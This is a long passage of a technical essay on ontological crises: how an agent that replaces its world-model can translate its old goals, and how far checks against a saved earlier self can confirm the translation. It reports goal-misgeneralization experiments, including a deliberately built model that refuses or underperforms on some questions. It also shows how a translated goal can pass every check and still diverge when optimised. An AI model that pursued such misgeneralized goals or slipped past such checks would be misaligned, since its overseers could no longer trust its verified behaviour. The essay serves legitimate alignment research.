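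The later self can misread the earlier self's goal because the earlier self acted on false beliefs. Suppose the earlier self wanted diamond and believed that heating graphite in a sealed jar would produce it. On five occasions it could have dug up real diamonds, but it heated graphite instead. The later self knows that this produces only hot graphite, and considers whether the earlier self wanted diamond or hot graphite. It assumes that the earlier self understood the physics and chose the wrong action 10% of the time by accident. Each heating then has a probability of 0.1 if the earlier self wanted diamond and 0.9 if it wanted hot graphite. After five heatings, the evidence favours hot graphite by $9^5$ to 1, or 59,049 to 1.

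More observations would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Random slips tend to cancel out over a long history, but a false belief pushes the agent's choices in the same direction every time. The later self therefore has to include the old belief when it explains the earlier behaviour. If the agent wanted diamond and thought heating graphite would produce it, it would also heat graphite 90% of the time, so the five observations no longer favour either goal. Other behaviour may distinguish the two. If the agent opened each jar, tested whether the contents scratched glass and threw them away when they didn't, it probably didn't want hot graphite.

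The later self can't infer the old values without reconstructing much of the old world-model, including how that model's mistakes affected the agent's choices. Part of the original translation problem then reappears in the model of the agent's behaviour, where it may be harder to notice. Because the later self makes this reconstruction and derives the translated goal from it, the reconstruction can't serve as an independent check on that goal.

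## Finding cases that both world-models can describe

A saved copy of the earlier self can judge a case only if something links that case to the old model. The link could be a map from new states to old ones, or a shared history of actions and observations that the earlier and current selves each interpret with their own model. These two links can lead to different verdicts even in an environment as simple as a five-position corridor.

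### Fitting a map between the models

De Blanc expects two models of the same reality to resemble each other because both resemble that reality, so he looks for the map between their states that comes closest to one-to-one.

Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ be the old and new models' transition tables for an action $x$, and let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be their sensor tables. Every table has one column per state. In a transition table, the column lists the probabilities of the next state, and in a sensor table, it lists the probabilities of the possible readings. The method jointly fits two maps, $\phi$ from new states to old ones and $\phi^{-1}$ from old states to new ones. Both maps are also tables of probabilities. For the corridor, $\phi$ has five columns, one for each new position, with four numbers in each.

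With good maps, either model can simulate the other. To simulate the new model, a program takes a new state, converts it with $\phi$, looks up the effect of the action in the old model, and converts the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly:

$$\phi^{-1}\, T_0^x\, \phi \approx T_1^x$$

The multiplication runs from right to left. The old model should be just as easy to simulate, so $\phi\, T_1^x\, \phi^{-1}$ should be close to $T_0^x$. The models should also agree about the sensors, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$ and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ should be close to $A_0$.

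De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution $P$ and an approximation $Q$, it is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log_2 \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The divergence is zero if $Q$ matches $P$ exactly. It grows as $Q$ gives less probability to things that $P$ makes likely, and it is infinite if $Q$ rules out something that $P$ allows. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. De Blanc treats the models' own tables as true and the simulated ones as approximations. He adds up the divergences of all the columns, and a program adjusts both maps in small steps to reduce the total. (The formula printed in his paper has an extra map in each sensor term, so the tables can't be multiplied. His prose describes the comparison given here.)

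In the corridor, a step right from the new middle position always leads to new position four. The simulation of this step starts by using the published $\phi$ to convert the middle to old position two with a probability of 0.503 or old position three with a probability of 0.496. The step right moves these to old positions three and four. Then $\phi^{-1}$ sends old position three to new position four with a probability of 0.715, and old position four always to new position five. The simulation ends in the correct place with a probability of 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36, so this column adds about 1.5 bits to the error. The total error over all the columns, calculated from the published figures, is about 10 bits. No pair of maps can reduce it to zero, because the corridors differ in length.

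The same measure gives a backward map an infinite error. At the left end of the new corridor, the camera is certain to show the left end, but the map converts this position to the old right end, where the old model gives that reading zero probability.

But the program doesn't use the utility function, so it can blend two positions with very different values as easily as two with the same value. If old position two held a charger and old position three a pit, the map would still make the middle of the new corridor about half of each. The method also becomes impractical for larger models. A corridor of 20 positions, with a lamp that is on or off at each, has $20 \times 2^{20}$ states, or about 21 million. A map between two models of that size would have over 400 trillion entries.

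### A goal that the map blurs

The goal in de Blanc's paper, to stand at the right-hand end, is easy to translate because the map sends the old right end to the new one with certainty. Suppose instead that the goal is to stand in the second position from the left. Neither this variation nor the comparison of histories that follows is in the paper, but both can be worked out from the published map. The four old positions have values 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the five new ones have translated values 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The middle position gets about half the value of the second, even though standing in the middle doesn't meet the goal.

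The figure is 0.503 because the middle has no good counterpart in the old model. It is not the probability that the agent is in the right place, since it would be the same even if the later self knew exactly where it was. An agent that can either stand in the middle for certain or toss a coin between position two and a worthless position will choose the middle, because 0.503 is more than 0.5. The corridor is symmetrical, so that margin of 0.003 probably reflects only where the program stopped searching.

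The old goal was ambiguous in a way that nobody could have noticed. In a corridor with four positions, the second from the left is also the third from the right. The old utility function assigns a 1 to that position but doesn't include either description. In a corridor with five positions, the second from the left is position two and the third from the right is the middle one, and the old utility function gives no reason to prefer either.

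### Comparing verdicts on histories

A history avoids the need to convert states at all. Let $h$ be a record of commands and camera readings. The old model turns it into probabilities for the old positions, and the new model turns it into probabilities for the new ones. If $U$ is the old utility function and $U'$ the translated one, the two values to compare are

$$V_0(h) = \sum_{s \in O_0} P_0(s \mid h)\,U(s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_1(h) = \sum_{s^* \in O_1} P_1(s^* \mid h)\,U'(s^*)$$

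The history is a shared case if both models give it a probability above zero. Neither formula uses $\phi$ to describe the case, so the two values won't match automatically, even if $\phi$ produced $U'$.

De Blanc's models include no probabilities for where the agent starts. The simplest solution is to begin every record at a wall, where the camera reading fixes the position in both models. For the goal of standing in the second position from the left, the earlier self then gives these verdicts:

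| Position in the new model | Earlier self's verdict, starting from the left wall | Earlier self's verdict, starting from the right wall | Value under the published map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | none | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 |
| 4 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | none | 0 | 0 |

As with the goal of getting as far right as possible, the earlier self judges the middle differently depending on the route. Its verdicts are consistent, because in its own model the two walks end in different places. It in effect looks for the second position from the left when the walk starts at the left wall, and for the third position from the right when the walk starts at the right wall.

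No goal that gives each of the five positions a single value can match both verdicts. A value of 0.5 for the middle would miss each verdict by 0.5, and this is almost exactly what the published map does. The later self could match both by tracking which wall it touched last, then valuing position two if it was the left wall and the middle if it was the right. This goal would agree with every verdict in the table, but it would preserve the earlier self's miscount of the corridor as if the designers had wanted it.

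The shared cases end where verdicts are missing. Three steps right from the left wall produce the record that is impossible under the old model, so the old model can't represent that case. Three steps left from the right wall lead to another case it can't represent. No shared history that begins at one wall reaches the other.

Longer records are more likely to contain readings that the old model doesn't allow. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten moves from the left wall, 441 (43%) produce only readings that the old model allows. For twenty moves, the share falls to about 15%. The designers can recover some of these records by cutting them at the walls. In both models the reading at a wall fixes the agent's position, so earlier moves add no information about where it is. For example, the old model rules out a walk across the whole corridor followed by two steps back, but both models can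 describe the two steps back on their own. Cutting would do harm if the goal depended on the past, such as having visited position two at least once.

The edge is less sharp if sensors can fail. Suppose the old model allowed the camera to miss the right-hand wall one time in a hundred. A record of three steps right from the left wall with no sign of the right-hand wall would then have a probability of 0.01, not zero. The earlier self would conclude that it had reached the right-hand end and the camera had failed, and it would give a confident verdict on a place where the agent isn't standing. The same record has a probability of 1 under the new model, so it is safer to compare the two probabilities and set aside any record that is far less likely under the old model. Any cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary, so the designers should choose it before they see the verdicts.

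Histories have another advantage for large models. Each model only has to interpret the records the designers choose, so nobody has to fill in a table of trillions of entries. But the designers learn nothing about states that no record reaches. The two models also have to divide time the same way. De Blanc leaves time steps of different sizes as an open problem for his maps, and the problem affects histories too. If the new model predicts every tenth of a second and the old one every second, someone has to decide which readings to show the earlier self.

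### Who describes the case

In the corridor, the earlier self can read the record directly. For a more complicated case, the designers might have the later self or a translator with no stake in the result describe it in the earlier self's terms, but any of these methods can hide something from the earlier self.

Raw observations give a describer the least influence, but they omit whatever the sensors don't register. A record of a sealed jar's weight and colour may not show whether the crystals inside are diamond or a good imitation, so the earlier self will assign a value based on its best guess. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's paper said that people often care about things that ordinary sensors fall far short of determining. More sensors would help with the jar, but they would help less with a goal such as keeping a promise, where the same behaviour can be sincere or insincere.

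Someone also has to select the records. If they all start at the left wall, a translated goal that gives position two the value 1 and everything else 0 will match every verdict, however many records the designers collect. The designers won't learn that the earlier self sometimes valued the middle. The sample should therefore include as many different routes as possible to the same new state.

A description by the later self can include facts that no sensor recorded. For instance, the later self may know that the jar contains diamond because it made the contents. But when the old terms don't fit a case, even an honest later self can determine the verdict by its choice of words. If the agent is in the middle of the corridor, the later self can truthfully say that the agent is two steps from the left wall, which the earlier self will understand as position three, worth 0. It can also truthfully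 say that the agent is two steps from the right wall, which the earlier self will understand as position two, worth 1. If it mentions both facts, the earlier self will conclude that the description is wrong, because no position in the old model is two steps from both walls. That answer is more useful than either number, because it shows the designers that the case doesn't fit the old model.

The later self could also say that the agent is in position two or position three with equal probability. The earlier self would then answer 0.5, and the designers couldn't tell this answer from the one it would give if the agent were merely unsure of its position. They should require the describer to report separately how sure it is of the facts and how well the old terms fit them.

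A neutral translator might be an engineer, or a separate AI system that hasn't seen the translated goal and so can't favour it. This helps if the later self has an interest in the result. Several translators are better than one, because they may disagree where the old terms fit badly. If five translators each chose at random between calling the middle "position two" and "position three", all five would agree only one time in sixteen. But translators often share habits. Five people who count from left to right will all write "position three", and their agreement will hide the other possibility.

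The designers can at least test a translator on cases that also have a raw record, by showing one copy of the earlier self the record and another copy the translator's description. If the two verdicts often differ, the designers have reason to distrust the translator on cases without a record. If the verdicts usually agree, that is weaker evidence that the translator is reliable on those cases, since they may be the ones the old terms fit worst.

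### Concepts that the new model must contain

We can describe a case in old terms only if those terms still correspond to something. Wentworth and Lorell prove conditions under which they must, for terms that are latent variables, the hidden variables that a model uses to explain its observations.

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of what the agent observes, and suppose both models give them the same joint probabilities. Let $\Lambda_0$ be a latent variable in the old model and $\Lambda_1$ the latent variables of the new one. The new model has to satisfy a condition called mediation, which requires that once $\Lambda_1$ is known, $X_1$ carries no further information about $X_2$:

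$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda_1) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda_1)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda_1)$$

The old variable must satisfy redundancy, which means that either part of the observations is enough to determine it, so $\Lambda_0 = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. If both conditions hold, $\Lambda_0$ is a function of $\Lambda_1$. Intuitively, this is because everything the two parts have in common must pass through $\Lambda_1$, and $\Lambda_0$ is something they have in common.

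That function counts as a map here because it recovers the old variable from the new ones. It depends only on the two models and the observations, so it exists whatever the translated goal is.

A natural latent is a single variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. If the old variable $\Lambda_0$ satisfies mediation, the guarantee also requires redundancy. To prove this, suppose the new model's latent variable is a copy of $X_1$, which is allowed. Given that copy, $X_1$ provides no further information about $X_2$, so mediation holds. If $\Lambda_0$ is to be a function of any latent variable the new model might use, it must therefore be a function of $X_1$ alone. The same argument with a copy of $X_2$ shows that $\Lambda_0$ must also be a function of $X_2$ alone.

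In the corridor example, this separates easy goals from hard ones. Suppose the agent has two identical cameras, and the old and new models agree on how often each pair of readings occurs. In the new model, the agent's position determines both readings, so mediation holds. Either camera reveals whether the agent is at the right end, so redundancy also holds for that fact, and the new model must contain it. But neither camera can distinguish old position two from old position three, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the second position from the left, the goal that the published map blurred.

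The approximate form of the theorem uses the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$, which is the average number of bits still needed to determine $Y$ once $X$ is known. If mediation fails by at most $\varepsilon_{med}$ bits, and either part of the observations determines the old variable to within $\varepsilon_{red}$ bits, then

$$H(\Lambda_0 \mid \Lambda_1) \leq \varepsilon_{med} + 2\,\varepsilon_{red}$$

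In the paper's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and repeats the experiment. All biases are equally likely at the start. The two batches nearly always have the same majority side, except when the coin is close to fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority side. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the two batches. A model that describes the coin only by its bias therefore determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

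The approximation is essential. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a post from June 2026, considers a random bit and a copy of it. If the copy is perfect, two people who each see one of them can both work out the same bit. If a fresh random bit replaces the copy 1% of the time, they can no longer both work out anything informative with certainty, although the two variables still share 0.955 bits of statistical information. Someone who sees the noisy copy lacks only about 0.045 bits of information about the original, which is well within the error that the approximate theorem allows.

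When quantities vary continuously, a variable that accounts for everything two measurements have in common can't be fully recovered from either one alone, according to *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (July 2026), which studies noisy measurements with a joint normal distribution. The missing information increases as the measurements become more alike, approaching half a bit, and disappears only if they are identical. The post reports nearly the same amount for a die of unknown bias, since a second run of rolls doubles the data and halves the variance of the estimate. This probably matters little for many goals. With a roughly fair coin, a second batch of 1,000 flips reduces the standard error of the estimated bias from about 1.6 percentage points to 1.1. That won't affect a goal that depends on whether the coin is heavily biased, but it may affect one that depends on the exact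 bias.

The requirement that both models make the same predictions is more troublesome, because nearly equal predictions are not enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which two agents consider a channel that carries a million bits. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated, and each gives the opposite view a probability of about 1 in $2^{50}$. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by Kullback-Leibler divergence, because 50 bits of evidence would turn either view into the other. Yet the first agent's natural latent contains the whole million-bit message, while the second agent's is empty. The post proves a weaker bound for latents built in one particular way, but calls it mediocre because it gets worse as the number of variables grows.

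A commenter questioned whether this is a defect, arguing that a short paper describing a decisive experiment can change how researchers understand the brain, although it contains very little information compared with the brain. If that is right, a small amount of evidence can justify replacing an agent's concepts, and a designer can't conclude from a small change in predictions that the old goal still makes sense.

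*Minimal motivation of natural latents* points out that the two agents could in principle settle such a disagreement by experiment, because they predict different things. The earlier self can't settle it this way, because the saved copy has to keep its old beliefs to remain the earlier self. The designers can instead restrict the comparison to observations that both models predict alike. In the corridor, both models predict the same readings for up to two steps from a wall, so the designers can look for common concepts there and leave out the third step.

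They still need some observations on which the models agree. *Condensation*, another theory of how different minds come to share concepts, also starts from some agreement. According to *Condensation and relevance*, the theory assumes that two agents agree on a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and argues that under further conditions they will also share more abstract concepts.

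A correspondence that is guaranteed to exist still has to be found. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents who want to communicate must work out which words refer to which natural latents. If "carbon" was a natural latent in the diamond agent's old model, the theorem implies that some function of the new model's variables recovers it, but doesn't determine whether that function counts protons or electrons. To find out, the designers need records that the old model can describe and in which the two counts differ.

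## How much agreement on shared cases proves

Once the designers have collected shared cases, they can count how often the earlier self's verdict differs from the value under the translated goal. If the two agree in all 300 cases, the designers can put a limit on how often they would disagree about similar cases. But many different goals can agree with the earlier self in all 300, and some of them would lead the agent to do the opposite of what its designers wanted.

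### The limit from a clean sample

Suppose the designers fix one translated goal in advance, decide how large a difference counts as a disagreement, and draw 300 shared cases at random. Let $p$ be the probability that a case from this source produces a disagreement. The probability that all 300 cases are clean is then $(1-p)^{300}$. If $p$ were 2%, this would happen only about 0.2% of the time. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ at which a clean sample has a 5% chance:

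$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

So the disagreement rate is below about 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* applies the same calculation to small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. For $n$ cases with no disagreement, the upper limit is about $3/n$, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. A single disagreement among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

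The 95% means that if the true rate were 1% or more, the designers would get a clean sample at most about 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this goal's true rate is below 1%, which also depends on how plausible the goal was beforehand.

The cases have to be independent. If the designers cut their 300 cases from 30 long records, and all the cases from one record tend to pass or fail together, they may really have only 30, and the limit rises to about 10%. They also have to fix the sample size in advance. A translated goal that disagrees on 1% of cases will eventually produce 300 clean cases in a row, on average after about 1,900 draws, so designers who start again after every failure will sooner or later get the result they hoped for. (Designers who try several candidate goals and keep one that passes need a stricter limit for a similar reason.)

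*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to keep checking without this error. It bounds the probability that an AI system's next output will contain a kind of failure not yet seen. The bound holds simultaneously at every step of testing, so a developer can look at it after each test and stop when it is low enough. Designers could use this method to learn whether new kinds of disagreement are still turning up. But the basic guarantee assumes that the tests are independent draws from the tasks the system will face after deployment. An extension allows for a known difference between the test tasks and the deployment tasks, but no reweighting can make up for a kind of task that never occurs in testing.

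This is a serious limitation because the agent changed its model partly to act in situations the old model handled badly, and a 1% limit on shared cases does not apply to any others.

Even within the shared cases, the calculation gives every case the same weight. Suppose one case in 10,000 concerns rebuilding the entire diamond factory. A random sample of 300 will contain no such case 97% of the time, so a clean result provides almost no evidence about the decision that matters most.

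Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare failures from small samples. A language model may refuse a dangerous request in a test and still have a small probability of answering it, so they measured that probability for each request and extrapolated from the ten highest values. Using 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their forecasts about misuse. Designers could similarly record the size of every mismatch, including those too small to count as disagreements, and extrapolate from the largest. The method assumes that later cases come from the same distribution as the test cases, and it cannot be used if every mismatch is exactly zero.

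### Goals that match every verdict

Stuart Armstrong borrows two kinds of object from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky to show how little a perfect match can establish. Rubes are smooth red cubes that don't glow at night. Bleggs are furred blue eggs that do. The agent's old model records only colour and texture, and it predicts that an object is red exactly when it is smooth. The agent's goal is to have as many red objects as possible. The new model also records shape and whether an object glows.

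Let each of the features red, smooth, cube and dark be 1 if an object has it and 0 if it doesn't. A translated goal can give each object the value

$$\alpha \cdot \text{red} + \beta \cdot \text{smooth} + \gamma \cdot \text{cube} + \delta \cdot \text{dark}$$

and add up the values of all the objects. A rube has all four features, so its value is $\alpha+\beta+\gamma+\delta$. A blegg has none, so its value is 0. Any four weights that add up to 1 therefore reproduce "count the red objects" perfectly, as long as the world contains only rubes and bleggs.

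Judging more cases doesn't narrow the choice of weights. Every rube imposes the same condition, that the four weights sum to 1, and bleggs impose none. Armstrong imagines environments with a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs. Even if the earlier self judged all of them, the designers would know no more about the weights than they did after the first rube.

The weights can even have the wrong sign. Armstrong gives the example of cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red. These weights also sum to 1, so the goal passes every shared case, although it counts redness against an object. The candidates come apart only on objects that mix the features:

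| Object | Colour only | Texture only | Equal weights | Colour reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Red, furred, glowing egg | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

The reversed goal might go unnoticed for a long time. Armstrong points out that it causes no trouble even when the agent can see only an object's colour. As long as red things are always smooth, dark cubes, the agent will infer a red object's other three features and value it at 1.

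The reversed goal becomes a problem if the agent has blue paint. Painting a rube blue lowers its value from 1 to 0 under the original goal but raises it from 1 to 2 under the reversed one, so an agent with the reversed goal will paint every rube it can reach. None of the shared cases included a blue cube, because nobody had a reason to make one. Past cases are therefore a poor guide to what an agent will do with a new goal, since the agent will look for whatever scores highest under that goal and may produce a lot of it.

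Armstrong also describes two agents that classify the objects by entirely different features. If one uses colour and texture and the other uses shape and glow, they will agree about every rube and every blegg. The same could be true of an agent's earlier and later selves. Their agreement would show that the features occur together in the sample, which both models already predicted.

### Agents that passed in training

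The same ambiguity arises when people train an agent by reward, because the rewards specify what the agent should do only in the situations that training includes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper about getting AI systems to report what they know, formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of optimal behaviours under every distribution of situations used in training. The paper proves that an agent trained in such an environment may pursue the wrong goal elsewhere while keeping its abilities, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

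The experiments on goal misgeneralization show what trained agents do when several goals fit every situation they have encountered. But the experiments didn't involve a change of world-model, so they can't show how often a translation will go wrong.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated the problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although the training reward had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape.

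The experimenters also found that two parts of the coin agent had learned different goals. One part chose the actions, and the other estimated how valuable each situation was. The estimates were highest when the agent stood at the end wall, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference to them. But when the experimenters made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. If an earlier self is built this way, designers who ask for its value estimates may get approval for a goal that doesn't match how it used to behave.

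In the coin game, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made a great difference. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how many such levels an agent needs. In one of its three tasks, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that usually lies in the top left corner of a maze. The paper calls a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the wrong goal (reaching the corner) perfectly there and do badly at the right one (reaching the cheese). It proves that if distinguishing levels are rare enough, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal can still count as approximately optimal in training.

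The experiments then varied the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training, agents kept learning the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two of the tasks and about 1% in the third. So an agent can still learn the wrong goal from a training set that contains many counterexamples to it.

A check on shared cases can miss rare counterexamples too. Suppose the translated goal is wrong on 0.5% of the shared cases. It will still pass a check of 300 randomly sampled cases about 22% of the time.

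When the agent does settle on one of several goals, its preferences can be quite orderly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, some of them with a second goal after the first. They then offered the agents 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair. The training did not determine how an agent whose goal had been a red cross should choose between, say, a red ring and a black cross. Yet when Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs they had held back.

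In these mazes, shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, but the agent that Langosco and colleagues offered a yellow gem had gone by colour. Which feature an agent follows apparently depends on details of the agent and the features, and good performance in training doesn't reveal those details. The agents' history also mattered, because values from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have.

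Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. Designers who know how the later self learned its goal may therefore be able to guess which features it relies on and which cases to test. But the study used one type of network, one training method and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once.

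The clearest recent example is artificial. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to imitate two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly when they are labelled A and refuses when they are labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers to questions labelled A. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

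The model was still able to answer the questions labelled B, but the reward had selected Alice, whose behavior included refusing them. In a further experiment, the labels were years. Training on questions marked 2025 left the model underperforming on those marked 2026 and 2027, and also training it on 2026 didn't improve its performance on 2027.

Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built these failures as an existence proof and don't claim that ordinary training produces anything like them. Their example with years still raises a problem for a check by an earlier self, because every recorded case dates from before the change of model and every new case comes after it. If the translated goal depends on the date, or on anything else that changed at the same time, agreement on the recorded cases can be perfect and still be no evidence of agreement on later ones.

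### Choosing cases that separate the candidates

A case helps to choose between translated goals only if they assign it different values. Suppose the designers consider four goals equally plausible, each of which counts a single feature: red, smooth, cube or dark. Asking about a rube is useless, because it has all four features and so every goal gives it 1. Asking about a red, furred, dark cube is better, but three of the four goals still give it 1. The most likely verdict is therefore 1, which rules out only the goal that counts smoothness.

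Two verdicts from the earlier self can identify the goal, which a trillion verdicts on ordinary cases could not do. The first is on a red, smooth, glowing egg. If the earlier self values the egg at 1, the goal must be "red" or "smooth", and if it values the egg at 0, the goal must be "cube" or "dark". The second is on a red, furred, dark egg, which decides between the remaining two candidates in either case because it is red but not smooth, and dark but not a cube.

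If the goal may be any weighting of the four features, the designers need a rube and three mixed objects. For instance, they could take a rube and change only its texture, then only its shape, then only its glow. If the earlier self values all three mixed objects at 1, the weights on smooth, cube and dark must each be zero, so all the weight is on red. The reversed goal would give these objects 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so it would fail on all three.

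Needing so few verdicts depends on the assumption that the features' contributions to the value simply add up. If the value can depend on the features in any way, each of the 16 possible combinations could have its own value. Rubes and bleggs settle only two of them, so the other 14 would each need a verdict. With 20 features, there are over a million combinations. Even a verdict on every combination would not rule out a goal such as "count the red objects, except for that one over there", which Armstrong also mentions. The designers therefore have to rely partly on a preference for simpler goals.

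The designers might first identify which features of the new model always occurred together in the old records. For the diamond agent, these include having six protons and having six electrons. The designers can then search for other records in which one feature occurred without the other, or create such a case by experiment, for example by ionizing a sample.

A program could do part of this search. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training methods in which an adversary selects the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese does badly when the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels and the agent practices them more. In the cheese task, this kept the agent from learning the wrong goal when only 1% of the original levels distinguished it from the right one. The best version succeeded in all three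 tasks at every nonzero share they tested.

For a translated goal, the program would search for situations where the agent's best action under the new goal gets the worst rating from the earlier self. The experiments suggest two ways this search could fail. First, an adversary that can only reselect existing levels finds nothing if none of them is distinguishing, so the program must also be able to construct new situations. Second, the adversary may rely on poor estimates of the best possible score. This happened with one adversary in a more complicated task with keys and chests, and the agent it trained did worse than an agent with ordinary training. The method also assumes that the reward is reliable in distinguishing levels, so the earlier self must be able to judge soundly the strange cases the program finds.

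The designers should keep hand-picked cases separate from random ones. The 1% limit applies only to random draws, so 300 hand-picked cases with no disagreement don't support it. But the designers can sample at random within a group of unusual cases. If mixed objects make up one shared case in 1,000, an ordinary sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. If the designers instead draw 300 mixed objects at random and find no disagreement, they can apply the 1% limit to mixed objects as a group.

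### Why the old model makes these cases improbable

The most informative cases tend to be those with the lowest probability in the old model. "Rube" is a useful concept because its features occur together, so an agent that sees a red object can expect it to be smooth. The more reliable this connection has been, the less probability the model assigns to exceptions. In Armstrong's old model, the connection is perfect, so a red, furred object has probability zero.

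This also conflicts with the precaution of setting aside records that are far less likely under the old model than under the new one. A strict cut-off will remove nearly every case in which familiar features that usually occur together appear separately, leaving only cases on which all the candidates agree.

A loose cut-off has its own drawback. Suppose the old model assigns a probability of one in a million to a red, furred object, and one in a thousand to a faulty texture sensor reporting fur on a smooth object. If the designers show the earlier self a record of a red, furred cube, it will consider a sensor fault about 1,000 times more likely than real fur, and will judge the cube as an ordinary, smooth rube. It will answer 1 if its goal is to count red objects and about 0.999 if its goal is to count smooth ones. Because these answers are nearly the same, the case does little to tell the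 two goals apart, even though it looks ideal for doing so.

More evidence can correct this. If a second, independent sensor also reports fur, the two explanations become about equally likely, and after a third, real fur is about 1,000 times more likely than three separate faults. An earlier self that counts smooth objects will then answer about 0.001, while one that counts red objects will still answer 1. So for each unusual case, the designers should ask the earlier self both what it thinks it is looking at and how much it values that object. But if the old model gives red, furred objects a probability of exactly zero, no number of sensors will convince the earlier self that it has been shown one.

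## Whether the earlier self can judge what it could not represent

Suppose the diamond agent uses new instruments to find a black powder that burns like charcoal but weighs about a sixth more per atom. The later self recognizes it as carbon-14, whose nuclei have six protons and eight neutrons, while nearly all carbon nuclei have six of each. The earlier self has no concept of a neutron, and in its model every type-6 atom weighs 12 units. If the designers ask the earlier self to value diamond made from this powder, it could return no verdict, a default value, its verdict on the most similar old case, or the verdict it would reach if someone taught it about neutrons.

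### A default value

The easiest answer to program is a fixed number $d$ for anything the old model can't describe. Suppose the later self can either dig up 40 grams of ordinary diamond or use the same effort to make diamond from the powder. The first option is worth 40 and the second $d$. The agent will dig if $d$ is 0 and use the powder if $d$ is 100, whether the powder would yield a gram of diamond or a tonne. A high $d$ also gives the agent a reason to seek out anything its earlier self couldn't describe, including things that have nothing to do with diamond.

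Arbital describes an agent that can only believe in classical atoms. When it sees evidence of nuclei, it concludes that the world it observes is a simulation and tries to make diamond in the universe outside. Nobody chose this default. Arbital points out that the agent behaves exactly like one that believes in nuclei but assigns the same value to every universe containing them.

To see why, let $C$ be the universes in which carbon atoms are basic objects and $N$ the universes in which they are not, and suppose no action can change which kind the agent lives in. If every universe in $N$ has the value $d$, the expected utility of an action $a$ is

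$$EU(a) = P(C)\,EU(a \mid C) + P(N)\,d$$

The second term is the same for every action, so only the first can affect the choice, even if $P(C)$ is one in a billion. An agent that is almost certain its carbon has nuclei will still choose its actions based only on the remote possibility that it doesn't.

So the size of the default determines what the agent chooses when it can pick between outcomes its earlier self could describe and outcomes it couldn't. Otherwise the default makes no difference. A discovery about the foundations of physics usually gives the agent no such choice, because if any atoms have nuclei, they all do.

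Designers may not realize that an answer is a default. If they show a saved copy of Arbital's agent a jar of diamond, it will value the contents as usual. If they then add the results of an experiment that reveals nuclei, the copy will infer that the jar is part of the simulation and contains no real carbon, so it will value the contents at about zero. The designers could misread this as a dislike of diamond with nuclei. They can check by asking about the same object with and without the new evidence. If the value of a familiar object collapses, the evidence has probably changed where the copy thinks real carbon exists, not how much it values carbon.

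Arbital suggests that people can react similarly. Someone who learns that people are made of atoms may feel that nothing matters any more, because human desires respond to people as the brain normally represents them, not to a description of particles. If this person rates a world described in particles as worthless, that is poor evidence that they have stopped caring about their friends.

### The verdict on the nearest old case

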